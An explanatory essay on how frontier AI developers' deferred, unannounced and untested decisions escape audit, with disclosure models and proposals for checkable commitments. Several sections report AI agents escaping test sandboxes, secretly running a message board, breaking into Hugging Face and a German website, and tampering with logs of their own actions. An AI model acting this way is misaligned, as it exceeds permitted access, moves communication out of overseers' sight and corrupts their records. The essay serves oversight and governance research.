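# Accountability for AI development decisions: how deferred and unannounced choices escape audit, and how to make decisions checkable

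## What counts as a development decision, and what makes one checkable

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and are known as frontier developers. They choose what a model learns from, which dangers staff test it for, and who may use it and when, and these choices affect people who have no part in making them. A development decision is any such choice about training, testing, safeguarding, using, releasing or withholding a model, including a choice to wait.

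Outsiders see few of these choices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Scrutiny therefore tends to begin after a release, when most of the choices have already been made. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions and calls for companies to keep records of the earlier ones that made it inevitable.

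### One model, from training run to retirement

Before training a model, a company must choose the data and the training environments, which are the simulated tasks where the model practises and earns rewards, and decide which environments to filter out. It must then decide whether to start the run and, later, whether to continue it. The public rarely hears of these decisions. An exception came in August 2026, when OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal tests.

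During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model, called checkpoints, and chooses which tests to run on each. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before outsiders first get access to a new model. For later versions, staff make a quicker comparison with the last checkpoint that was fully assessed. They repeat the full assessment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the company believes the gain could undermine its earlier case that the risks were acceptable. A decision not to repeat it can therefore rest on the company's judgement that the earlier case still holds, and nothing visible happens when the company makes that judgement.

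When something goes wrong during training or testing, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has staff judge whether it counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is, and whether the law requires the company to report it. Staff can get these judgements wrong even when acting in good faith. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got past network restrictions in OpenAI's internal training and security tests, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, even though they had full access to their own systems throughout.

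Developers next decide whether the model is dangerous enough to call for stricter rules. They set out these rules in a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the framework requires a specified response. Such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review of one framework by the research institute GovAI.

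Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment as well as test scores. OpenAI describes its ruling as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It made one such ruling public in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, posted on 7 August 2026, which announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. A company has much less reason to publish a ruling that a model has not yet crossed the threshold. Google sets alert thresholds a little below its real ones, as an early warning. If a model sets off an alert and Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the real threshold still distant, its response may include changing the alert threshold. That can be sensible, since an alert that goes off too early is of little use, but outsiders would want to know about the change.

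By this point, the company may already be using the model internally. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first, because AI researchers are these companies' scarcest labour and a developer that automates their work can pull further ahead of its rivals. Competition also gives the developer a reason to keep quiet about internal deployment. Google separates ordinary internal use from high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research or building the company's security infrastructure. For models that reach its thresholds for research automation or misalignment, Google requires a review only before high-risk use begins, so whether a use is reviewed beforehand depends on how staff classify it.

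The risk report required by Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) can cover such cases. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, whether or not there has been a launch, and it covers the risks of all the company's released models and certain internal ones. In it, Anthropic must also review the decisions it made between reports to put those internal models to use.

A model is released with a system card, in which the developer describes its tests, risks and safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the adoption of such documents as uneven. After release, the company has to keep deciding whether to restrict the model, withdraw it, retire it or leave it alone. OpenAI undertakes to consider every six months whether its published risk assessment of its most capable models needs an update. It will not consider one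 necessary if, for example, a more capable model is due in less than a month. Retirement is easy to forget. An agent keeps carrying out its instruction after the person who set it up has moved on, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would give every agent an expiry date.

At any of these points, a company can also defer a decision, which means postponing one that is due or foreseeable, so that the existing course continues without anyone having approved it. An unannounced decision is one that someone has made but that outsiders don't know exists.

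### Who decides, and who else has a stake

Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision afterwards, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek, so these arrangements may change.

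At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, then rule on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway.

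Google's framework is less specific, leaving the decision on whether remaining risk is acceptable to "the appropriate governance function". Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) gives slightly more detail, stating that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases and that a council of senior managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet, complements the forum.

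In each company, then, insiders make the ordinary decisions. Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest here, because a developer judges whether its own system is too risky to release while also pursuing capability, speed and market position. They list users, insurers, investors and policymakers as the outsiders who have the most to gain or lose but can do little to examine or contest what the company does.

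Some outsiders have a legal interest as well. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions when they let OpenAI restructure. One concession requires the directors to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. To enforce this, an attorney general would first have to learn which decisions the directors had made and why.

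### Explanation, consequences and the power to stop

The standard definition of accountability comes from the study of government. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For an AI company, accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

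Explanation alone is not enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues call it answerability and argue that if a record can't change anything, the name on it is "decoration". The consequence can be a correction or a change in how the company works, not just a punishment. They also want reviewers to judge how someone reached a decision rather than how it turned out. If surgeons were ranked by death rate alone, for example, the easiest way to score well would be to refuse the sickest patients.

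Several kinds of outsider can help check decisions, with very different powers. An evaluator measures what a model can do and how it tends to behave. An external auditor is an independent body that uses non-public information to check whether the developer's claims are true and whether its practices meet the relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover how a company makes safety decisions, and also internal deployment, because a model can cause harm without reaching a customer. A supervisor can also order a company to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues model theirs on banking supervisors, who do not depend on the banks for pay and can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and finally to freezing a product.

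Suppose a developer has skipped a test of hacking ability that its own framework requires. An evaluator could run the test. An auditor could discover and report the omission. A supervisor could delay the next training run until someone has done the test.

The distinction matters for a newer role, the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this arrangement in September 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues class embedded evaluators as auditors, since they can look and publish but cannot halt anything, and object that an audit comes after the training run. That timing objection fits an annual inspection better than it fits the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, who would combine periodic reviews with automated monitoring and extra checks after major changes. The lack of power to halt anything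 is a problem in both cases. But a body that has power may still fail to use it in time. The Swiss financial regulator, for example, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### The five questions

A decision is checkable when an outsider can establish that it was made, when, by whom, on what evidence, and against what standard. The outsider can be an auditor bound to secrecy and need not be the general public. For sensitive matters, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company may keep the content of a record secret but never its existence.

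The hardest question for an outsider to answer is often whether anyone made a decision at all. If a company has not run a test, an outsider cannot tell whether it chose to postpone the test or overlooked it. The date of a decision shows what the company could have known at the time. It also shows whether objections came early enough to affect the decision, since staff can log a colleague's dissent afterwards and make it look as though someone had considered it.

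Rosenbacke and colleagues ask that the decider be a person with defined authority, "not a committee, function, or title". "The appropriate governance function" would therefore not be an adequate answer to who decided. One could object that large decisions are collective and that naming one person invites scapegoating. They reply that the record should also preserve the wider chain of evidence and challenge, and that naming a person prevents the decision from being attributed only to a committee.

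The evidence has to be what the decision-maker actually had, including unwelcome results. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Finally, the standard is whatever the company committed beforehand to judge the decision by. Without such a commitment, an outsider can disagree with the decision but cannot show that the company broke its word. Some standards are loose, and a checker then has to rely more on the written reasons. Google, for example, concedes that its risk assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

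Two invented cases show the difference. In one, a developer releases a model on 12 March. In the system card, it names the chief executive as the person who approved the release on 10 March. It also gives the results of the biological and hacking tests, compares them with thresholds it had published the previous autumn, and includes one reviewer's objection.

In the other case, the same developer has promised to test the models it uses internally for sabotage "regularly". Staff last ran the test in January. By April the model is writing much of the company's research code, and the people who run the test are busy with a launch. A manager says the test can wait. Nobody writes this down, and the company keeps using the model.

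| Question | The release | The postponed test |
|---|---|---|
| Was it taken? | Yes, the company announced it | Outsiders cannot tell a choice from an oversight |
| When? | Approval on 10 March | Some time after January |
| By whom? | The chief executive, by name | No name anywhere |
| On what evidence? | Published results and one objection | Nothing in writing |
| Against what standard? | Thresholds from the previous autumn | "Regularly", which sets no date |

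The release meets all five criteria, though it may still have been a mistake. The manager may have been right to put off the test, if the January results were reassuring and the launch was urgent. An outsider can't find out whether that was so, and a year later the company may not be able to either. Two lines in a decision register (a dated list of decisions with their owners and reasons) would have shown an auditor who put the test off, why, and until when.

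## How decisions escape review when nothing is announced or released

Nobody outside the company would have asked about the postponed sabotage test, because nothing visible happened on the day the manager postponed it. Most outside scrutiny of AI developers follows a public event, so a decision that produces no such event usually escapes outside review, however important it is. When a company launches a model, users report faults, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and rivals compare it with their own. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find that a model used only inside the company prompts none of these responses, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

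Lawmakers have largely kept the same trigger. Kwon and Casper compared the rules for frontier AI that the European Union, California and New York had adopted by January 2026, along with a bill in the US Congress. They trace the gaps to product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes a product before anyone uses it and that the danger begins when customers do. For example, the European rules require a developer to reassess a model when its capabilities change significantly, but the developer decides what counts as significant. The congressional bill would let officials demand a company's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned). But officials would first have to know which company to ask, and that requires information they could compel only through oversight.

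There is still a decent case for event triggers. A release has a public date, and for most products it is when people outside the company first face a risk. A large developer also makes more choices in a week than any outside body could read, and reviewing only at release keeps the workload manageable. But that review comes too late when a model can do harm before release, or when earlier choices have left little to decide. Some industries have already had to deal with this problem. Kwon and Casper mention American nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and drug companies, which must send the regulator their trial protocols before testing starts.

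### The forms an unseen decision takes

A developer can avoid ruling that a model has crossed a threshold by leaving the threshold vague. The laws in California and New York cover internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that neither defines key trigger terms such as "extensively". A company can therefore avoid deciding that it has reached that level by not settling how much use counts as extensive. A developer's own framework can have the same weakness. Anthropic, for example, has faced a dispute over a threshold tied to whether AI has doubled the pace of its research.

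Skipped tests are hard to document because they leave no results, but a missing document is easier to spot. In April 2025 OpenAI released its GPT-4.1 model without a system card and told the news site TechCrunch that none was coming, because the model was not at the frontier. Outsiders noticed almost at once because they expected the card on the release date. They would have had no such date if OpenAI had kept the model for its own staff. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts alleged something closer to a skipped test. They wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. The break-in proves that the isolation failed, but OpenAI may have checked it and missed the problem.

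A company may also have a reason to skip risk assessments. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe a badly designed duty that requires a developer to report whatever its risk assessments find but sets no minimum standard for doing them, so the developer can comply most easily by assessing less.

A developer can use a model internally from deployment to retirement without any public event. Stix and colleagues think a growing number of the most advanced systems will likely be used only by their developers, some for their entire period of service. These models can also be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to change code or launch training runs. Customers would never get such versions, so no launch would prompt outsiders to ask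 about them.

A company can also withhold a model without the public knowing. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it, as the company explained about a year later in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). Although many people would applaud that decision, it left the public with an outdated picture of how far the technology had come, and nobody outside the company could ask what it was doing with the model in the meantime. By contrast, OpenAI announced its delay of the Astra model in August 2026, so people could argue about whether the delay was long enough or even sincere.

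Companies also edit their policies. In April 2025 OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework with a list of changes. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at the company, compared the two versions and pointed out that the list didn't mention that OpenAI had narrowed its commitment to test fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports a broader criticism from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, and it describes many companies as retreating quietly. These changes were not all equally quiet. Anthropic published its change in a new numbered version of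 its policy, which anyone could compare with the old one.

Finally, a company can withhold what it learns. Reuters reports in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German website in the spring of 2026 and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. The public learned of this on 4 September, from outside research and two people familiar with the matter. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI acknowledged the episode after weeks of silence. Nine days before the story broke, the company had published a long technical account of the Hugging Face break-in.

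### Nondecisions

Political scientists ran into a version of this problem more than sixty years ago. Robert Dahl and others had studied power in American cities by examining who got their way in contested decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected, in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), that this method misses anyone who can keep a question from coming up. They imagine a professor who resolves to raise a grievance at the next faculty meeting but stays silent when the moment comes, so the minutes show a harmonious meeting. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they used the term nondecision-making for the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by shaping a community's values, institutions and procedures.

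They distinguished this from deciding not to act. Someone who decides to wait has still made a decision, whereas in a nondecision the matter never reaches the point where anyone has to choose. The manager who put off the sabotage test made a decision, and an auditor might find some trace of it in an email. But suppose a company's procedures require a safety review only before a launch. Staff may never ask whether a model already being used for the company's research needs a review, in which case an auditor will find no email about it.

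Raymond Wolfinger objected to the theory in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971). He argued that countless things don't happen in a city, so a researcher who picks out some of them as suppressed issues may only be recording which issues the researcher cares about. Matthew Crenson offered one way around this problem in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed an air pollution law in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, did not pass one until 1962. East Chicago's law gave Crenson a reason to treat Gary's thirteen years of inaction as something that needed explaining.

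Wolfinger's objection applies fully to an AI company, which could always have run one more test. Calling an omission a failure requires a comparison like Crenson's. The omission could be compared with what the same company does before a release, what a rival does with a similar model, or what the company promised to do.

### OpenAI's unreleased agents and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so there was no upcoming launch at which outsiders would have asked about it. OpenAI staff were running its models with reduced safeguards to measure how good they were at hacking.

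According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left the first note for other agents on 12 May, in internal software that the company used for something else. The notes grew into an improvised message board. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board to move through the company's network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

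In early July the agents' activity made the software stop working. OpenAI opened a security incident, removed the credentials the agents had exposed and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. The leaders of the response did not know the board existed, and they restarted the hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had built a new board, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

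Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI didn't know either. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a separate alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents. They connected the agents to the breach on 20 July, and the company announced the connection on 21 July.

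Letting the evaluation run on after the alert of 27 June and restarting the tests in July were clearly development decisions, but neither produced anything an outsider could have noticed. What happened in late May is harder to classify. The observation never reached the people who might have stopped the tests, which could be called a nondecision, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone was keeping the question off the agenda. An ordinary failure to pass information along explains it at least as well.

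OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The attorneys general's letter cites people familiar with OpenAI's practices who say that its evaluations generate so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. Some allowance for hindsight is fair, because the alert of 27 June may have looked minor among so much data. To judge the on-call staff fairly, someone would have to establish what information they had that day.

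OpenAI gave access to two outside organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, METR and Redwood Research, which published 91 pages on how the agents behaved. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, whereas Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives the window as 26 June to 13 July. Both windows exclude May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company investigated and responded. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, remains an open question. So even after a very public event, the choices of the people supervising the agents went largely unexamined.

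OpenAI might have come forward without Hugging Face's announcement, since its own alert led staff to the agents. But it said nothing about the German website for weeks, which makes that harder to assume.

### Why California's reporting rule did not apply

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the term covers death or injury resulting from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control over a model, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The break-in at Hugging Face caused none of these harms.

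That leaves incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena go through the conditions, which must all hold. The agents may have used deception, though in July the public evidence didn't settle it. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. They think this condition arguably holds, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED, however, reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The last condition, that the incident show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, is the hardest to meet, because this one did limited financial damage and hurt nobody.

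The state took the narrow view at a legislative hearing on 10 August, where an official from the governor's emergency services office said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Sixteen days later, METR and Redwood Research published evidence that the agents had tampered with the logs of their own actions, which bears directly on whether they had deceived their developer. The state did not have that report when its official spoke, and the report existed only because OpenAI had given the investigators access. Arnold and Llerena had already identified the flaw in July. Incident reports are supposed to produce this sort of information, so it makes little sense to require the information before anyone has to file one.

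OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposed definition, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would have covered the July break-in. It arguably would not have covered the message board in May or the decision to continue after 27 June, at least given what staff understood at the time, because it still requires an event that involves a third party. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, suggests that the extra costs would also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that the protections may be needed anyway.

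### What an outsider can learn from silence

A company that reports no incidents may have had none, may be hiding them, or may not have found them. In July, KQED pointed out that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had reported no similar incidents, and warned that this did not mean there had been none. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards. Anthropic already had evidence of its own incidents but had not looked for it before OpenAI's announcement. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations.

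Economic theory at first suggested that silence should reveal much more than it does. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that under certain conditions secrecy should unravel. Suppose every developer has run a safety test scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores safer and all scores equally likely. Each developer can publish its true score or say nothing. If outsiders assume that silent developers are average, they rate them at 0.5, so every developer with a higher score publishes. Outsiders then realise that the remaining developers scored below 0.5 and rate them at 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

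The argument assumes that outsiders know each developer has a score. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the result in *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). Suppose a developer has a score with probability p, and a developer without one cannot prove that it has none. A developer with a bad score can then keep quiet and pass for one that never ran the test.

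How bad must a score be before hiding it pays? Call the cutoff x. Developers with scores below x stay silent, and one with a score of exactly x doesn't care either way, so x must equal the rating that outsiders give to silence. That rating is an average over two groups. Developers with no result make up a share 1 − p of the total and have an average quality of ½. Those hiding a bad result make up a share px, and their average is x/2. Hence

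x = [(1 − p) × ½ + px × x/2] / [(1 − p) + px]

which rearranges to px² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0. The positive solution is

x = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

By the same algebra, the overall chance that a developer stays silent is √(1 − p), and the share of silent developers that are hiding something is 1 − √(1 − p).

| Chance that the developer has a result (p) | Scores it can hide | Chance of silence | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
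|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | below 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | below 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When outsiders think there is a 50% chance that the test took place, they rate a silent developer at 0.41, only slightly below the 0.5 they would give a developer they knew nothing about. Seven in ten silent developers have nothing to report. When outsiders put the chance at 99%, nine in ten silent developers are hiding a bad score, so outsiders rate them much lower.

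If outsiders can establish that a developer ran a particular test, p for that test goes to 1 and the original unravelling argument applies, even though the score is still secret. Even a bare list of the tests a company has run, or of the decisions it has taken, therefore reduces what the company can hide. A developer with a bad score won't volunteer the list, so it has to have promised one before it knew the results, or someone else has to be able to compile it.

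The model simplifies by assuming that developers can keep quiet but can't lie, that publishing has no downside for them, and that every reader agrees on which results are bad. In practice, a published result may help competitors, and Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that such a downside keeps some firms silent even when everyone knows they have the information. Readers may also disagree about which results are bad. A finding that an AI model is alarmingly good at hacking may worry a regulator and impress an investor, and The Next Web quotes a journalist who suspects that OpenAI enjoys both the boast and the credit for slowing down.

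Outsiders in the model also know p and draw the right conclusion from silence, but real people tend to be too trusting. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran the game as a laboratory experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Players who received no information were not suspicious enough, and players with bad scores profited by withholding them. A company whose readers are this trusting can hide more than the table suggests.

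The assumption that chance decides who has a result is the one most likely to cause trouble in AI, because developers choose which tests to run. If everyone can see that a test took place and will assume the worst when the developer publishes no score, a developer that expects a bad score does better not to run the test. Arnold and Llerena warn about this incentive. Revealing that tests took place therefore works best alongside a minimum list of required tests.

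### Twenty-seven entries and one score

Reviewers need to know how many times a company ran a test, because it may have published only the result it liked. The best-documented example in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, uses the votes to rank the models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh, Sara Hooker and colleagues reported that a few companies could test many private variants of a model there and publish only the score they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models.

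The number of entries matters because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, even when the published score is real and nobody has falsified anything. Suppose 27 entries are equally good, and noise in the votes moves each score somewhat above or below its true value. On average, the highest score will be about two standard deviations too high, where a standard deviation is the typical size of the noise. If the noise is around 10 points, the winner gains about 20 points by luck. Similarly, if a single entry has a one in twenty chance of reaching a certain score by luck, the chance that at least one of the 27 reaches it is about 75%.

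LMArena disputed much of the paper. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 2024, that any developer could submit more entries, and that showing scores for models the public cannot use would make no sense. It also objected to simulations that treat a company's variants as equally good. That objection is fair, because variants do differ, and a company that tries several and releases the one people like best has to some extent found a better model. The two standard deviations are therefore what luck alone would produce, not an estimate of how much Meta gained. But the objection doesn't help a reader who sees one score and doesn't know that 26 others exist.

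The rules did change somewhat. Shortly before the paper appeared, users discovered that the Llama 4 entry near the top of the ranking was a version Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one it had released. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that it was updating its own policies to prevent such confusion. After the paper came out, LMArena also agreed to revise how it chooses which models voters compare, but it still defended private testing.

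With safety tests, a developer may be tempted to publish the lowest score instead. It could measure how often each of 27 checkpoints attempts sabotage and publish only the lowest rate, which would make the model look safer than it is by the same two standard deviations. A reader who knows how many checkpoints were tested can roughly correct for this. Among entries of equal quality, luck improves the best result by about 0.6 standard deviations when there are two entries, 1.5 when there are ten and 2 when there are 27. A better fix is to choose the version first and then run the test on it again, because the luck that got it chosen doesn't affect the new result.

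## Writing commitments so that delay and silence can be judged

Outsiders can treat a company's silence as a failure only if the company has set a date for reporting. The manager who put off the sabotage test broke no promise, because the company had committed only to running it "regularly". If it had promised to publish a result by the last day of each quarter, anyone who found no new result on 1 April would have known that the company was late.

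Developers rarely write commitments this way. Judges have faced the same problem with government agencies that fail to act, and their rulings show what a duty must contain to be enforceable.

### What courts can do about inaction

US law lets a judge "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance (2004), conservationists asked for such an order against the Bureau of Land Management, which looks after federal land. Congress had told the bureau to keep certain areas suitable for preservation as wilderness, and the conservationists complained that it was letting off-road vehicles damage such areas in Utah. The Supreme Court unanimously refused. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a court can step in only when an agency has failed to take a discrete action that the law requires. The bureau had to achieve a result but could choose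 how, so there was no single act for a judge to order. A judge who tried to enforce the result would end up supervising the bureau's daily work.

Scalia contrasted this with a statute that gave the telecoms regulator six months to issue rules on connecting telephone networks. If the regulator missed the date, a court could order it to issue rules but could not tell it what to put in them. Where a statute requires an act but sets no date, judges ask whether the delay is reasonable, and they have sometimes allowed delays of years.

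The conservationists also pointed out that the bureau had written in its own plan for the land that it would monitor vehicle use. The Court read this as a statement of what the bureau intended to do if it had the money and no more urgent work. The justices would not enforce the statement without a clear sign that the bureau had meant to bind itself. AI developers' safety frameworks contain many similar statements of intent.

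In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for executions. The agency refused and gave its reasons, so everyone knew that it had made a decision, and when. The Court still held that judges should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce, because an agency has to weigh its budget and priorities, and judges usually have no standard for saying that it weighed them wrongly. The presumption gives way if Congress has supplied guidelines. The prisoners lost because they could not name a standard, so a developer's promise needs to include one. It also needs to specify a required act, because the Utah conservationists lost when they could not name one.

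The law also requires agencies to respond to petitions for regulation and to explain any refusal. In 1999 environmental groups petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and in 2003 it refused. The Supreme Court reviewed that refusal in Massachusetts v. EPA (2007) and found the agency's reasons inadequate. A developer could adopt a similar rule by letting its auditor, or any board member, ask in writing whether a model has reached a threshold, and requiring a named person to answer within ten working days. If no answer came by then, the company would be in breach.

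No court would apply these rulings to a company's safety policy, and they rest partly on keeping judges out of the executive branch's business. But the same practical difficulty applies to companies, because anyone who accuses one of failing to act has to be able to say what it should have done and by when.

### One clause, two readings

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed the company's thresholds on all three hacking evaluations. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out.

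OpenAI had written that "large-scale internal deployment" of such models would require "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". Misalignment means a model working against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, said that OpenAI had gone ahead without these safeguards and had therefore probably broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

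Midas argues that a High rating in cybersecurity is enough to trigger the requirement, because OpenAI attached no other condition except the scale of use. OpenAI relies on the neighbouring column of the same table, which describes the risks. One risk is that a model able to hack "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, could get around the company's controls. OpenAI said it had meant the safeguards only for models with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy.

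OpenAI's reading has some support. Safeguards normally address the risk listed beside them, and elsewhere in the framework OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy in a model that is already High. But the company wrote other conditions into the list of safeguards and could easily have written this one. The best evidence of how a reader with no stake understood the text is probably *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. The post said that High hacking ability called for misalignment safeguards in large-scale internal deployment, but qualified this with "probably". The plain reading favoured Midas, but there was already doubt about it ten months before the dispute.

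The dispute depended on the wording, because OpenAI had conceded most of the facts. It monitored internal use of the model only after the event, and it wrote in the system card that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. It also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) records Midas's reply that the company could not then prove the model lacked that ability, and that it should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

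Nobody has publicly settled the matter. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law, and the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, raised the issue again in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Those agents had worked on their own for days, so the safeguards now seemed to be required even on OpenAI's reading. The company had committed in February to making its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, but it set no date. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

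### The clause rewritten

A drafter could fix the clause without making it much stricter. The numbers in this version are invented, and a real developer would have to choose its own.

| Part | Redrafted text |
|---|---|
| Act promised | Safety staff write a report showing that the company's monitoring can stop a harmful action by the model before it takes effect, and the decider approves or rejects it. |
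| Trigger | The Safety Advisory Group records that a model is High in cybersecurity, or that it cannot rule this out. |
| Threshold | The report is needed before more than 100 employees use the model, or before any agent built on it runs unattended overnight, whatever its long-range autonomy. |
| Deadline | The decider rules within 14 days of the trigger. |
| Decider | The head of safety, whom the company names, or a named deputy. |
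| Default | Until the decider approves the report, the company keeps use of the model below the threshold. |
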